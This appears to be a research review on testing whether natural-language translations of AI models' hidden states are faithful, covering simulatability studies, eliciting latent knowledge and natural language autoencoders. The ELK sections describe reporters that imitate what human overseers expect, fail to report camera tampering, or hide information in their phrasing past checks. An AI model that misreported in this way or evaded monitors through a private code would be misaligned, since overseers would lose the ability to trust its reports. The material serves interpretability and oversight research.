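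The choice of proxy can even reverse a result. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that edits a model's prompts to find out what causes odd behaviour. One model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the system renamed two of the code's parameters. The researchers then trained models to explain their own behaviour, using explanations drawn from such experiments, and tested whether the models' explanations helped a simulator predict the effect of further edits. They helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Testing only a weak simulator would therefore have suggested that the training worked.

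### Guessing without the translation

A capable listener may also guess correctly without using the translation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models various explanations of how text classifiers worked and asked them to predict each classifier's outputs. One classifier, for example, read a biography and named the person's profession. Each classifier had got half of its test cases wrong, so a language model that always gave the true answer would match the classifier only half the time.

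Simulators given only a task description and the category names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, matched the classifier in more than 70 per cent of cases on several datasets. To do so, they must have reproduced at least 40 per cent of its errors, presumably because the same texts were difficult for both. Adding explanations made little difference. One explanation method associated "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another treated "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against that category. On a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, both methods led to the same average score of 0.712.

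Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_0" is meant to stop simulators from relying on what they know about professions. Poché and colleagues found that, with these labels, the best explanation simply revealed that "Class_0" meant "surgeon". It contained nothing about how the classifier worked, but it let the simulators solve the task themselves again.

They recommend that researchers include many cases where the model under study makes mistakes, use tasks that general knowledge cannot solve, compare several simulators, and add a deliberately uninformative explanation that leaks the labels. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models might make better use of explanations.

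The driving game passes the simplest check of this kind. Its proxy scored 50 per cent with random phrases, the same as guessing, so it could not identify the situation without a real message. A language model that reads translations of another language model's activations will often start with much more information about the situation, so it is essential to compare its score with and without the translation.

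Even when a listener uses the text, the useful part may contain little information about the model that wrote it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, gave a judge (another language model) the reasoning that a Llama model had written for one question about a passage. The judge then predicted Llama's answer to a different question about the same passage, and the reasoning raised its accuracy by 24 percentage points. When the judge used Llama's reasoning to predict two other models' answers, accuracy still rose by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the benefit therefore seems to have come from information about the passage and the task, and only the rest could be specific to Llama.

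In the same experiments, Hong and Roth used a separate method to find the sentence in the passage that most influenced a model's answer. The judge's accuracy rose by 10 to 17 points when a fixed template quoted that sentence, but by only about 2 points when a language model rewrote the evidence as more natural prose. The rewriting may have dropped details that the template preserved, so fluency itself may not have caused the smaller gain. But a reader who saw only the rewritten version would have no sign that anything was missing.

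### Confidence and accuracy

People have the same difficulty telling whether an explanation has helped them. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict the answers of a "robot", which was the language model GPT-4. Each volunteer saw a yes-or-no question with the robot's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered version of the question, first without the robot's explanation and then with it.

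With explanations, the volunteers' average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Seeing each question a second time may account for some of the extra confidence. Hong and Roth measured how sure people were of their predictions, which is related to but not the same as how convincing they found the explanations.

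The volunteers' comments help explain the gap. Explanations were useful when they stated a rule that also applied to the altered question. In other cases they supplied a plausible detail unrelated to the robot's next answer. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred from this that the robot would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth call such an explanation a "persuasive narrative" and found that it could lead people to replace a correct prediction with a wrong one.

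They also gave the task to language-model judges, which were poor substitutes for the volunteers. On the questions that people had answered, a judge made the same prediction as a person only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. Explanations also appeared to help the judges far more than they helped people. Across three models' explanations, accuracy rose by about 31 points for a weaker judge and about 15 for a stronger one, but by only 2 for people. Part of this difference may arise because the judges could decline to guess, while the volunteers had to answer.

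Other evidence is more favourable to explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers improved other models' predictions at every level of confidence the explaining model expressed. Among leading proprietary models, explanations given with greater confidence improved predictions more, although confidence did not indicate whether the answer was correct. These results suggest that explanations often contain information about behaviour, but they don't show whether human readers can recognise which explanations contain it.

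Making explanations look better also doesn't reliably make them more accurate. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compared several ways to guide an image classifier's explanations during training. Two made the explanations more plausible but were less consistent at improving how well they matched the model's decision process. Another made the classifier rely less on misleading shortcuts, but its explanations matched that process less well.

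### Human captions as the answer key

In the driving game, the correct answer was the agent's real situation, but later work on free-text translation judged the results against something a person had written. Levy and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play a game with photographs. The Sender looked at a photograph and sent six symbols from an alphabet of 64, and the Receiver had to pick out the same photograph from ten. The nine alternatives were random photographs in some games, and in others came from different categories or from one broad group, such as animals. In the hardest games, they all shared the target's category, such as giraffes. The Receiver chose correctly between 71 and 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

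The translator was a neural network already trained on English. It learned from a collection of the agents' messages and a separate collection of image captions, with no information about which caption belonged with which message. Levy and colleagues scored each translation by comparing it with five captions that people had written for the photograph and keeping the best match.

Their main measure was BLEU, a standard score from 0 to 100 for how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a reference text. Average scores for the four games ranged from 6.08, for the game that drew on one broad group, to 9.21, for the game with different categories. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07. Chinese captions translated the same way scored 5.65, although the system had far fewer of them than agent messages to learn from. These comparisons show that the agents' messages contained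 patterns the translator could use, but not that it recovered what the messages meant.

A second measure, CLIP, uses a separate model to score how well a text fits an image. The best translations averaged 0.19, less than a third of the way from the score for untrained agents (0.15) to the score for real captions (0.29). Levy and colleagues found that translations usually captured the main object or theme of a photograph but lost finer details. Some also added things that were not in the photograph, such as one that ended with "and a mouse". The researchers suggest that the translator had learned how long captions usually are and added words to reach that length.

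A more basic problem is that the people who wrote the captions knew nothing about the agents. Suppose a message meant "large object, plain background, seen from below". An accurate translation would match few captions and score low. The translation "A giraffe standing in a field" would score much higher if the message happened to accompany photographs of giraffes, even if nothing in the Sender's network had identified the animal.

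In Levy and colleagues' hardest game, the word "giraffe" doesn't help the Receiver when all ten photographs contain a giraffe. They suggest that the agents relied on features such as camera angle, background and object size. Yet translations from this game had an average BLEU score of 7.41, higher than in the game with mixed animals. The system could produce text that resembled human captions but left out what the agents probably needed to communicate.

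### Agents that communicate about noise

An earlier experiment gives direct evidence that agents can succeed without the concepts people would use. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) studied a simpler game in which a Sender and a Receiver both see two images. The Sender knows which one is the target and sends a single symbol, usually from a set of 100, and the Receiver must pick the target. The training photographs covered 463 concepts, such as beavers and bayonets. In one version both agents saw the same two photographs, and in the other they saw different photographs of the same two things. The second version should have encouraged them to communicate about the things themselves.

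The researchers then replaced the photographs with random noise, without any further training. Agents from the same-photograph game still chose correctly 95 per cent of the time, and agents from the different-photograph game 87 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The noise contained no objects to name, so the symbols must have conveyed something else about it.

Bouchacourt and Baroni also measured which photographs each agent's network represented as similar. In successful runs of the same-photograph game, the two agents' similarity patterns had a correlation of 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the pattern in the image data they received. On a scale where 1 means identical, two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the original data and −0.27 in the Sender's network. Photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the data and 0.94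 in the network.

On average, photographs of the same thing became less alike inside the networks. This counts against one innocent explanation, that the agents had stopped distinguishing between such photographs because the game never required it. If they had, the photographs should have become more alike.

In a further test, the researchers showed the Sender 1,000 pairs of noise vectors and switched which vector in each pair was the target. The Sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of pairs. This suggests that the symbols expressed a comparison between the two inputs, such as "the one with more of this feature", rather than naming something in either one.

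If a translator paired these symbols with captions, it might learn that one of them often accompanies photographs of beavers and translate it as "beaver". The translation could help a listener choose between two photographs, but it would attribute to the Sender a concept the Sender may not have used.

Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents had not extracted any information about concepts, which is a somewhat stronger claim than their results support. Success with noise proves that the agents could manage without concepts, but they might still have used concepts to some extent with photographs, and a correlation of 0.33 with the original data is weak but not zero. The result also may not apply to the agents that Levy and colleagues studied, because those Senders saw only the target, so they could not compare it with an alternative, and they had six symbols to describe it.

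The noise test would be easy to repeat with a translator attached. If the agents still succeeded and the translator produced captions about cats and sofas, the captions could not be reporting what the agents were communicating. Levy and colleagues propose a different check, translating a message into English and back into symbols, then having the Receiver judge how much of the original detail survived. The standard would then be the agents' own use of the message instead of a human caption.

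## Translators trained on a listener's approval

Researchers can also train a translator directly on people's judgments. The translator answers questions about an agent's hidden state, people rate the answers, and training makes answers like the ones they approved more likely. Hase and Potts could check their simulator's predictions against what the model did. People have no such check when a question is about something they cannot observe, which is when they most need a translator.

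Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave this problem its name and its standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Latent knowledge is information that a model represents internally but leaves out of its visible output.

### The diamond and the camera

A diamond sits in a building called the SmartVault, which has a camera, other sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. People cannot run the machinery themselves, so they train a network called the *predictor*. It receives the start of a video and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts how the video will continue. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan whose video looks best to them.

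Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or puts a false picture in front of the camera, looks as good on video as one that stops the thief. Extra cameras would help only until the system found a plan that looked good on all of them. But the predictor cannot predict the video correctly without modeling what happens to the camera, so its hidden state should contain something that corresponds to the tampering.

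Christiano and colleagues consider attaching a *reporter* to the predictor. The reporter is a translator that receives the predictor's state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on easy cases, where any theft or tampering is obvious, and hope it also answers correctly in harder ones.

This training could produce either of two reporters:

- The *direct translator* answers from what the predictor's state represents. If the state records what occupies each point in space, this reporter finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
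- The *human simulator* uses the state only to obtain the planned actions and the predicted video. It then works out what a person would conclude from them and gives that as its answer.

Their answers to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" differ in only one kind of case:

| Case | Predictor's state | Person watching the video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | present | present | yes | yes |
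| Theft with obvious tampering | gone | gone | no | no |
| Theft with undetectable tampering | gone | present | no | yes |

### Why approval cannot separate them

People can label the first two cases correctly, and both reporters give the approved answer in each. If people label 1,000 such cases without a mistake, the reporters tie at 1,000. If ten of the cases include undetectable tampering, people label those ten wrongly. The simulator still scores 1,000 because it makes the same mistakes, while the direct translator drops to 990. Christiano and colleagues think careful labelling could keep such errors rare, and they regard the tie as the harder problem.

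Better-informed labels penalise a reporter that simulates a poorly informed observer, but not one that simulates a better-informed observer. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and a labeller secretly exploits the ninth before labelling the case. An observer who checks only the twelfth, seventeenth and ninetieth would notice nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates this observer would contradict the label. A reporter that simulates an observer who checks all hundred would match every label, but would still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody understands. AI assistants could improve the labellers' understanding, but a reporter could then simulate people with that better understanding.

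The simulator might also be easier to learn, since the predictor may already contain a model of how people behave that a reporter could reuse. Christiano and colleagues do not rely on this, because learning to model people from scratch might still be simpler than translating a complicated predictor.

These arguments are about the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails, without estimating how likely that situation is. A real reporter might still be a direct translator, but its training scores would not show whether it was. Christiano estimated about a 50 per cent chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case.

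### Penalties on complexity and computation

Since both reporters can score perfectly, developers need another way to steer training towards the direct translator. One idea is to penalise complexity, because the direct translator only has to map the predictor's terms to human ones, while the simulator has to model how people reason.

The counterexample is a very large predictor, because the direct translator's dictionary grows with the predictor while the simulator's size depends only on the human model. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. Their predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block and think in terms of moving objects. To report an object, the direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that forms it, so its length grows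 in proportion to the pattern's size. The simulator stores only how objects behave, and that description grows more slowly. Once the objects are large enough, the penalty favours the simulator.

A penalty on computation has a similar weakness. The direct translator can look up facts that the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator has to reason its way to every answer. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, even looking up facts may take more computation than imitating a person. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about this penalty than about the one on complexity, because they could not rule out a set of training cases whose reasoning was hard enough to make imitation take more computation than direct translation.

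They also considered penalizing the reporter for the parts of the predictor's computation that it relies on. The predictor should establish that the diamond has gone before it finishes computing the video, so a direct translator could stop early and receive a smaller penalty. But a robber might first rig the camera to show a diamond permanently, and only then decide whether to steal it. At that point, what people will believe is certain, but what will happen is not. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either one saves computation, and it answers that the diamond is safe even if the robber then steals it.

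### Demands for consistency

People might catch a simulator by comparing its answers across many cases. In a numerical example from Christiano and colleagues, the vault stops robbers from stealing the diamond 1 per cent of the time. Some plans repeatedly read one location in the computer's memory, which looks harmless but can corrupt the camera's software. The predictor assigns such plans a 49 per cent chance of tampering, while people, who do not understand the step, put the chance at 1 per cent.

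Under these plans, the diamond looks safe about half the time. The direct translator reports tampering in 49 per cent of cases and a safe diamond in 1 per cent, and treats the two as independent. The simulator reports what people would infer from the video. When the diamond looks safe, people consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations, so the simulator reports each in about 25 per cent of all cases. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the video. If the two were independent, it would report both in about 6 per cent of cases. A person who examined many answers could notice the missing overlap and penalise it.

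A more elaborate simulator could avoid the penalty by starting with the answers people expect, searching them for suspicious patterns, and adjusting some until the patterns disappeared. Most of this work depends on the human model, so it might take less computation than direct translation when the predictor is very large. Christiano and colleagues call their argument for this "very far from watertight", and leave open whether some consistency check could give the direct translator a large advantage.

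The Alignment Research Center later ran a contest for new ideas, which drew 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes one that would require a reporter's answers to change gradually. For example, a robber raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, and so on, until the screen goes up between two frames and nobody can see it happen. The direct translator gives almost the same account of each attempt, while the simulator's answer changes abruptly at the first attempt that the camera misses. However, it is hard to decide which states are close together. If a predictor stores facts as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes its state but reverses the fact, so even an accurate translation has to change abruptly.

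### Answers that vary with the state

Undetectable tampering produces the same video as a safe diamond, so a simulator gives the same answer in both cases even though the predictor's states differ. Several contestants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state.

A reporter can earn this reward by using the state as a random seed, meaning a source of arbitrary numbers. Suppose a person watching a certain video would think the chance of tampering was 5 per cent. The reporter scrambles the predictor's state into a number from 1 to 100 and reports tampering if the number is 5 or less. Its answers depend on the state, can differ between two identical videos, and always describe something a person would consider possible, but they have no connection with what the state represents. Training would not expose this, because people label only cases they are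 sure about, and in those cases the reporter always gives the expected answer.

This counterexample applies to more than the diamond case. A translation that changes whenever the activation changes shows only that the translator received the activation, and the wording could still be arbitrary.

Other contestants wanted the answers to be useful as well as varied. A second model would try to guess the predictor's activations from the answers, and the reporter would get a higher reward when the guesses were more accurate. Recovering the activations from a scrambled seed would be hard, so this reward should favour meaningful answers. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could hide information in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The second model could learn this code, while people would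 still read the answers as ordinary English.

### What the causal diagrams prove

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) restated the problem mathematically using *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows connect variables to the things they affect. Some variables describe the world, some are the agent's decisions, and one is the reward. An arrow into a decision means the agent has that information when it decides. A variable the developers cannot observe has no arrow to the reward, since they cannot base feedback on it directly.

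Let Y be the variable in question, such as whether the diamond is present, and let o be everything the agent observes. An answer y is *truthful* if Y really equals y. It is *honest* if the agent's own model of the world, A, makes y at least as probable as any alternative y′:

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o).

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference between honesty and truthfulness with a football referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes. The referee rejects their accurate report and rules a goal offside, a decision that is honest but not truthful. A faithful translation of the referee's state would have to include the mistaken belief. The definition of honesty covers only the agent's best guess, so an agent that is 51 per cent sure and one that is 99 per cent sure give the same honest answer.

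An *evaluation simulator* gives whatever answer the evaluator considers most likely. It is a more general version of the human simulator, since the evaluator could be a machine. An agent is *robustly capable* if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every change in circumstances being considered. For suitable environments, Friedl and colleagues prove three results:

- If an agent's observations are enough to identify the true answer, there is a level of capability above which its best guess is always right. Honest and truthful answers then coincide.
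- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. This applies to any method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents.

The proof of the last result compares an agent that seeks the true answer with one that seeks the evaluator's answer. As long as the evaluator is right, both agents behave identically and earn the highest reward. A method that could return any agent with the highest reward could therefore return the second one, which gives wrong answers as soon as the evaluator does.

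The title overstates the theorem, which shows that a simulator is possible but not how likely one is. The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and developers can add penalties like those above or examine the network's internals. The proof does show that rewarding correct behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty.

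### Artificial readings of the state

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent share the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of those variables. Without this assumption, a reporter that simulates no one can still give wrong answers. It may answer every question by applying a fixed rule to the predictor's state, but the rule may give the words a meaning nobody intended.

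In a simple example, the state has ten binary digits and so can take 1,024 values. The fourth digit is 1 when the diamond is present, and the seventh is 1 when the video shows a diamond. People can check an answer only when these two digits agree, which happens in 512 of the states. A rule that gives the approved answer in all of those states can answer either way in each of the other 512, so there are 2⁵¹² such rules, a 155-digit number. Each rule makes the approved answers true if "the diamond is present" means only that the state is in the set that rule picks out.

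W. V. Quine described a similar problem for human languages in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist studying a language that nobody has translated hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the speaker might mean rabbit parts still attached to each other, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing at the animal does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and at a stage of its life. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but would first have to translate "same", and could adjust that translation to fit any of these meanings. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still conflict, and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

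Hilary Putnam reached a related conclusion through model theory, the branch of logic that studies how interpretations make sentences true. An interpretation assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each general term. In *Models and Reality* (1980), Putnam argued that an ideal theory, one that passes every test we could set, will be true under some interpretation as long as it is consistent and the world contains enough objects. Truth under some interpretation is therefore trivial to achieve. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he reinterpreted "a cat is on a mat" so that in the actual world "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, without changing the possible situations in which the sentence is true.

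The reporter's problem is partly milder than the one Quine and Putnam raised. Most of the 2⁵¹² rules disagree about some unchecked state, so more evidence could in principle separate them. Quine and Putnam were concerned with readings that no evidence of this kind can separate. If two readings give the same answers in every possible state, the diamond's owner can safely use either. The choice between them matters more to someone who wants to know which part of the network represents the diamond.

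### How far the readings can be narrowed

Preferring simple rules eliminates most of the artificial readings, because nearly all of the 2⁵¹² rules need a long list of special cases. Among rules that look at a single digit, only the one that reads the fourth digit and the one that reads the seventh match every approved answer. These correspond to the direct translator and a crude human simulator, so the original problem remains.

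Each new state that people can check also helps, because it halves the number of surviving rules. One reliable inspection of the vault when the fourth and seventh digits differed would decide between the last two. But in the worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider, no inspection that people can carry out would reveal the theft.

The remaining evidence is causal. Christiano and colleagues do not define knowledge, but they list signs that a model has it. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks a fact about the world, and improves the model's predictions because it does. In the ten-digit example, researchers could change only the fourth digit and let the predictor finish its computation. If that digit represents the diamond, other predictions that depend on the diamond should also change, such as the reading on a scale under the pedestal. Changing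 the seventh digit should affect only the picture.

Abram Demski won a prize in the contest for turning this idea into a training method. The method makes the smallest change to the state that alters the reporter's answer to one question, reruns the later parts of the predictor, and checks how the reporter's other answers change. A rule that classified states arbitrarily would be unlikely to produce a sensible pattern of changes.

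Putnam anticipated appeals to causation and replied that "cause" is one more word that needs an interpretation. David Lewis answered in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that a correct interpretation has to satisfy the causal requirement itself, not just make a sentence about causes true. Lewis also argued that some groupings of things are more natural than others and so better candidates for what words mean. His point about causation is particularly convincing for neural networks, because researchers can change a number and observe the result whatever they take "cause" to mean. But to interpret the result, they have to know which output is the scale reading, so the method works best when people already understand some parts of the predictor.

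It also works best when the predictor represents something close to the human concept. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that flu comes from *miasma*, or bad air, and an AI that represents viruses instead. If ten guests fall ill after a party, they suggest the reporter should say that miasma was present if an infection caused the illness, but not if someone poisoned the guests, because infection is the real process behind the pattern that people call miasma. Causal role gives a reasonable answer here, but they accept that the boundaries are fuzzy. A predictor whose concepts matched none of ours would leave more unclear cases, and the simplest available reading might then be the human simulator.

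### Experiments with a known answer

Researchers can test these concerns on questions that a model can answer and whose answers they already know. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) gave a seven-billion-parameter model one-digit sums with a user's proposed answers and asked it whether each answer was right. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing. If the amounts were spread evenly over that range, honest answers and constant agreement earned the same on average, much like the tie between the two reporters.

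The model wrongly agreed 47.4 per cent of the time before training and 47.9 per cent afterwards. Harris and colleagues then added a label to each prompt that described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When they tested the trained model with a label it had not seen in training, for an evaluator who could not be swayed, false agreement fell to 21.6 per cent and accuracy rose from 51.5 to 73.8 per cent. With shuffled labels, false agreement was 47.6 per cent. Results varied greatly between runs, and in three of the nine the model continued to agree out of habit. The method also requires trainers to know how unreliable each judgment is, which they would not know for tampering that nobody can detect.

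Another way to avoid human mistakes is to do without human labels. *Contrast-consistent search*, for example, trains a probe to make confident and opposite predictions for a statement and its denial, but properties other than truth can also meet this requirement. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this and other methods on mathematics problems with one correct and one incorrect solution. When they added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a different tense by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the character's opinion was more prominent in the model's activations.

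A second test used public statements labeled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning. The methods were meant to identify the accurate statements, but all except one group, which combined many probes, matched the political labels better than the factual ones. These methods were probes and prompts, not reporters that answer in free text, but they provide real examples of a simple, consistent reading that is not the intended one.

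Canavan and colleagues also tested whether training on easy questions carries over to hard ones. They trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to separate malicious computer commands from safe ones. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an eight-billion-parameter one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a test that mixed mathematics with political opinions, no method gave much lower confidence for the opinions, although they have no correct answer. A reporter with the same fault would give firm answers about things the hidden state does not determine.

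*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. On a task where five human annotators averaged 60 per cent accuracy, a method that used no human labels reached 80 per cent, the same as training on the correct answers. It therefore recovered information that imitating the annotators would have missed. The method failed when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, a simple rule but one unrelated to what the model had already learned about good poems.

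Models' reports about their own states can also follow the visible text. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected states such as pain, sadness and fear into models with seven or eight billion parameters and asked the models what state they were in. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, question wording and injection strength, the model never named injected pain as pain. In the remaining combination, the model named pain in 4 of 120 trials, but it also did so in 3 of the same 120 trials when it had only the text. Across all the injected states, reports matched those from the text alone in at least 98.7 per cent of trials. A human simulator would produce this pattern, but so would a model that had never learned to put the injected state into words. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, are closer to the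 reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined.

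## Translation tested by reconstructing the hidden state

Some entrants in the diamond contest wanted a second model to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has since built translators on this principle. Its paper *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that nobody can directly check whether a description of an activation is accurate, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. But researchers do have the activation's numbers. If a model can rebuild those numbers from the description alone, the description must carry information about them, regardless of whether a listener approves of it.

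A human simulator should do worse on this test than a direct translator. The simulator gives a real diamond and a perfect fake the same description, so the second model has to guess the same state both times and will be wrong at least once. A direct translator would describe the two states differently, so both guesses could be right. Reconstruction can therefore distinguish two reporters that approval could not, unless the simulator hides extra information in its phrasing, as the Alignment Research Center warned it might.

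### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the system in detail. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to restore the original. In a *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, the compressed version is a passage of English. The verbalizer writes the passage, and a second model, the *reconstructor*, tries to recover the activation from it. Both start as copies of the target model, which itself stays unchanged. One round trip goes like this:

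1. The target model reads some text, and the system records its activation at a single token. For the Claude models in the main evaluations, the activation comes from a layer two thirds of the way through the network. The system scales it to a length of 1.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces that token's embedding.
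3. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages, with fewer than 500 tokens in total.
4. The reconstructor reads only these passages, inside another fixed prompt. It has the same layers as the target up to the one that supplied the activation, and none after that.
5. A learned linear adjustment turns the reconstructor's own activation, at the last token of its prompt, into a guess at the original.

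The adjustment in the last step is necessary because, as Šekrst and Geld point out, the reconstructor's activation comes from reading a description inside a prompt, while the target's activation came from reading the original text.

If h is the original activation and ĥ is the guess, the error is the squared distance between them, ‖h − ĥ‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between their matching numbers. The goal of training is to minimize L, the average of this error.

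An error of 0.3 means little without something to compare it with, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the mean of all the activations. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

A made-up example with two numbers per activation shows what raises the score. The first number is 0.96 if the vault's video shows daytime and −0.96 if it shows night. The second is 0.28 if the predictor has registered tampering with the camera and −0.28 if it hasn't. All four combinations are equally common, so the mean is (0, 0). Every activation has length 1, so the average squared distance from the mean is 1 and FVE is 1 − L. The table gives the best possible guess for a daytime video with tampering, whose activation is (0.96, 0.28).

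| What the descriptions report | Best guess | Average squared error | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither fact | (0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| tampering only | (0, 0.28) | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| time of day only | (0.96, 0) | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| both facts | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| both, with "tampering" and "no tampering" swapped | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Descriptions that never mention tampering still score 0.92. The score depends on how much of the variation between activations the text accounts for, so a fact that accounts for little of that variation adds little to the score, however much it matters to the diamond's owner. Leaving out the tampering lowers the human simulator's score by only 0.08 here.

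The last row is worse because the descriptions are wrong about tampering every time, yet the reconstructor rebuilds every activation perfectly. It can do this because the errors are consistent, so it learns that "tampering" goes with −0.28. The descriptions have become a private code, which is wording that carries information from the verbalizer to the reconstructor but doesn't have its ordinary meaning.

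### Where the readable English comes from

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable, "or even to bear any semantic relation" to what the activation contains, and that training does not explicitly reward faithfulness. The readable English comes mainly from how they start the training and from a penalty they add to it.

A plain copy of the target model responds with nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it has never received one before. The researchers therefore begin with a *warm start*. They cut ordinary texts off at random points, record the target's activation at each cut, and have Claude Opus 4.5 write a short analysis of the text so far. The verbalizer learns to produce the analysis from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This stage alone typically raises the FVE to 0.3–0.4.

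The analyses are educated guesses about what another model would be doing with a text, rather than neutral summaries of it. Claude sees the text but not the activation. The prompt asks it for the four or five features that would be most useful to a language model for predicting the next words, and tells it to concentrate on what the model must be "thinking about". When a passage of Korean history broke off partway through the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty", Claude's analysis included the need to complete the dynasty's name.

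Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and inevitably introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these by using mostly ordinary text instead of conversations, so that Claude would have no assistant character to speculate about, but they did not study the question carefully. The warm start somewhat resembles the text generator that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about, which becomes more plausible but not more faithful by learning from written explanations. Even the layout of Claude's analyses, short paragraphs with topic headings, persists through the rest of the training.

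The next stage is reinforcement learning, which makes the verbalizer more likely to produce successful descriptions. For the open models, the verbalizer generates a group of descriptions of the same activation, and those with smaller reconstruction errors receive higher rewards. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, the first becomes more likely and the third less. At the same time, the reconstructor is trained on these descriptions to reproduce the original activations more closely. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same method with Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, with eight descriptions per group and 500 rounds of training.

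Because the two models adapt to each other, they can develop a private code. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers eventually produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

A penalty discourages this kind of drift. It uses the KL divergence to measure how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved from those it had just after the warm start. A garbled string would have been very unlikely at that point, so producing one incurs a large penalty. A large enough gain in reconstruction could still outweigh the penalty, so Šekrst and Geld overstate its effect when they write that it prevents descriptions that the reconstructor can exploit but people cannot understand.

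The penalty also does less to keep translations true than to keep them fluent. Suppose that after the warm start the verbalizer can already detect tampering and gives "tampering" a probability of 0.9 when it has occurred. Switching to "no tampering" would then incur a large penalty. But if the verbalizer can't yet detect tampering and gives each phrase a probability of 0.5, the penalty is the same for settling on either one, and the reconstructor can learn from either. The penalty therefore protects the ordinary meaning of a claim only where the warm start had already taught the verbalizer to make that claim correctly. The warm-start examples came from a model that had only the text, so the protection is likely to be weakest for information that the target holds but the text doesn't reveal.

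A translation could also score well by copying the text that the target had read, because the reconstructor could then process the same words and arrive at a similar activation. Such a translation would be readable and true, but a listener would learn nothing from it about how the target interpreted the text. The training texts are longer than the 500-token limit, so a translation can't copy them in full. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that NLAs sometimes quote whole sentences from the text, and they expect that stronger training could make this more common.

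### What the scores measure

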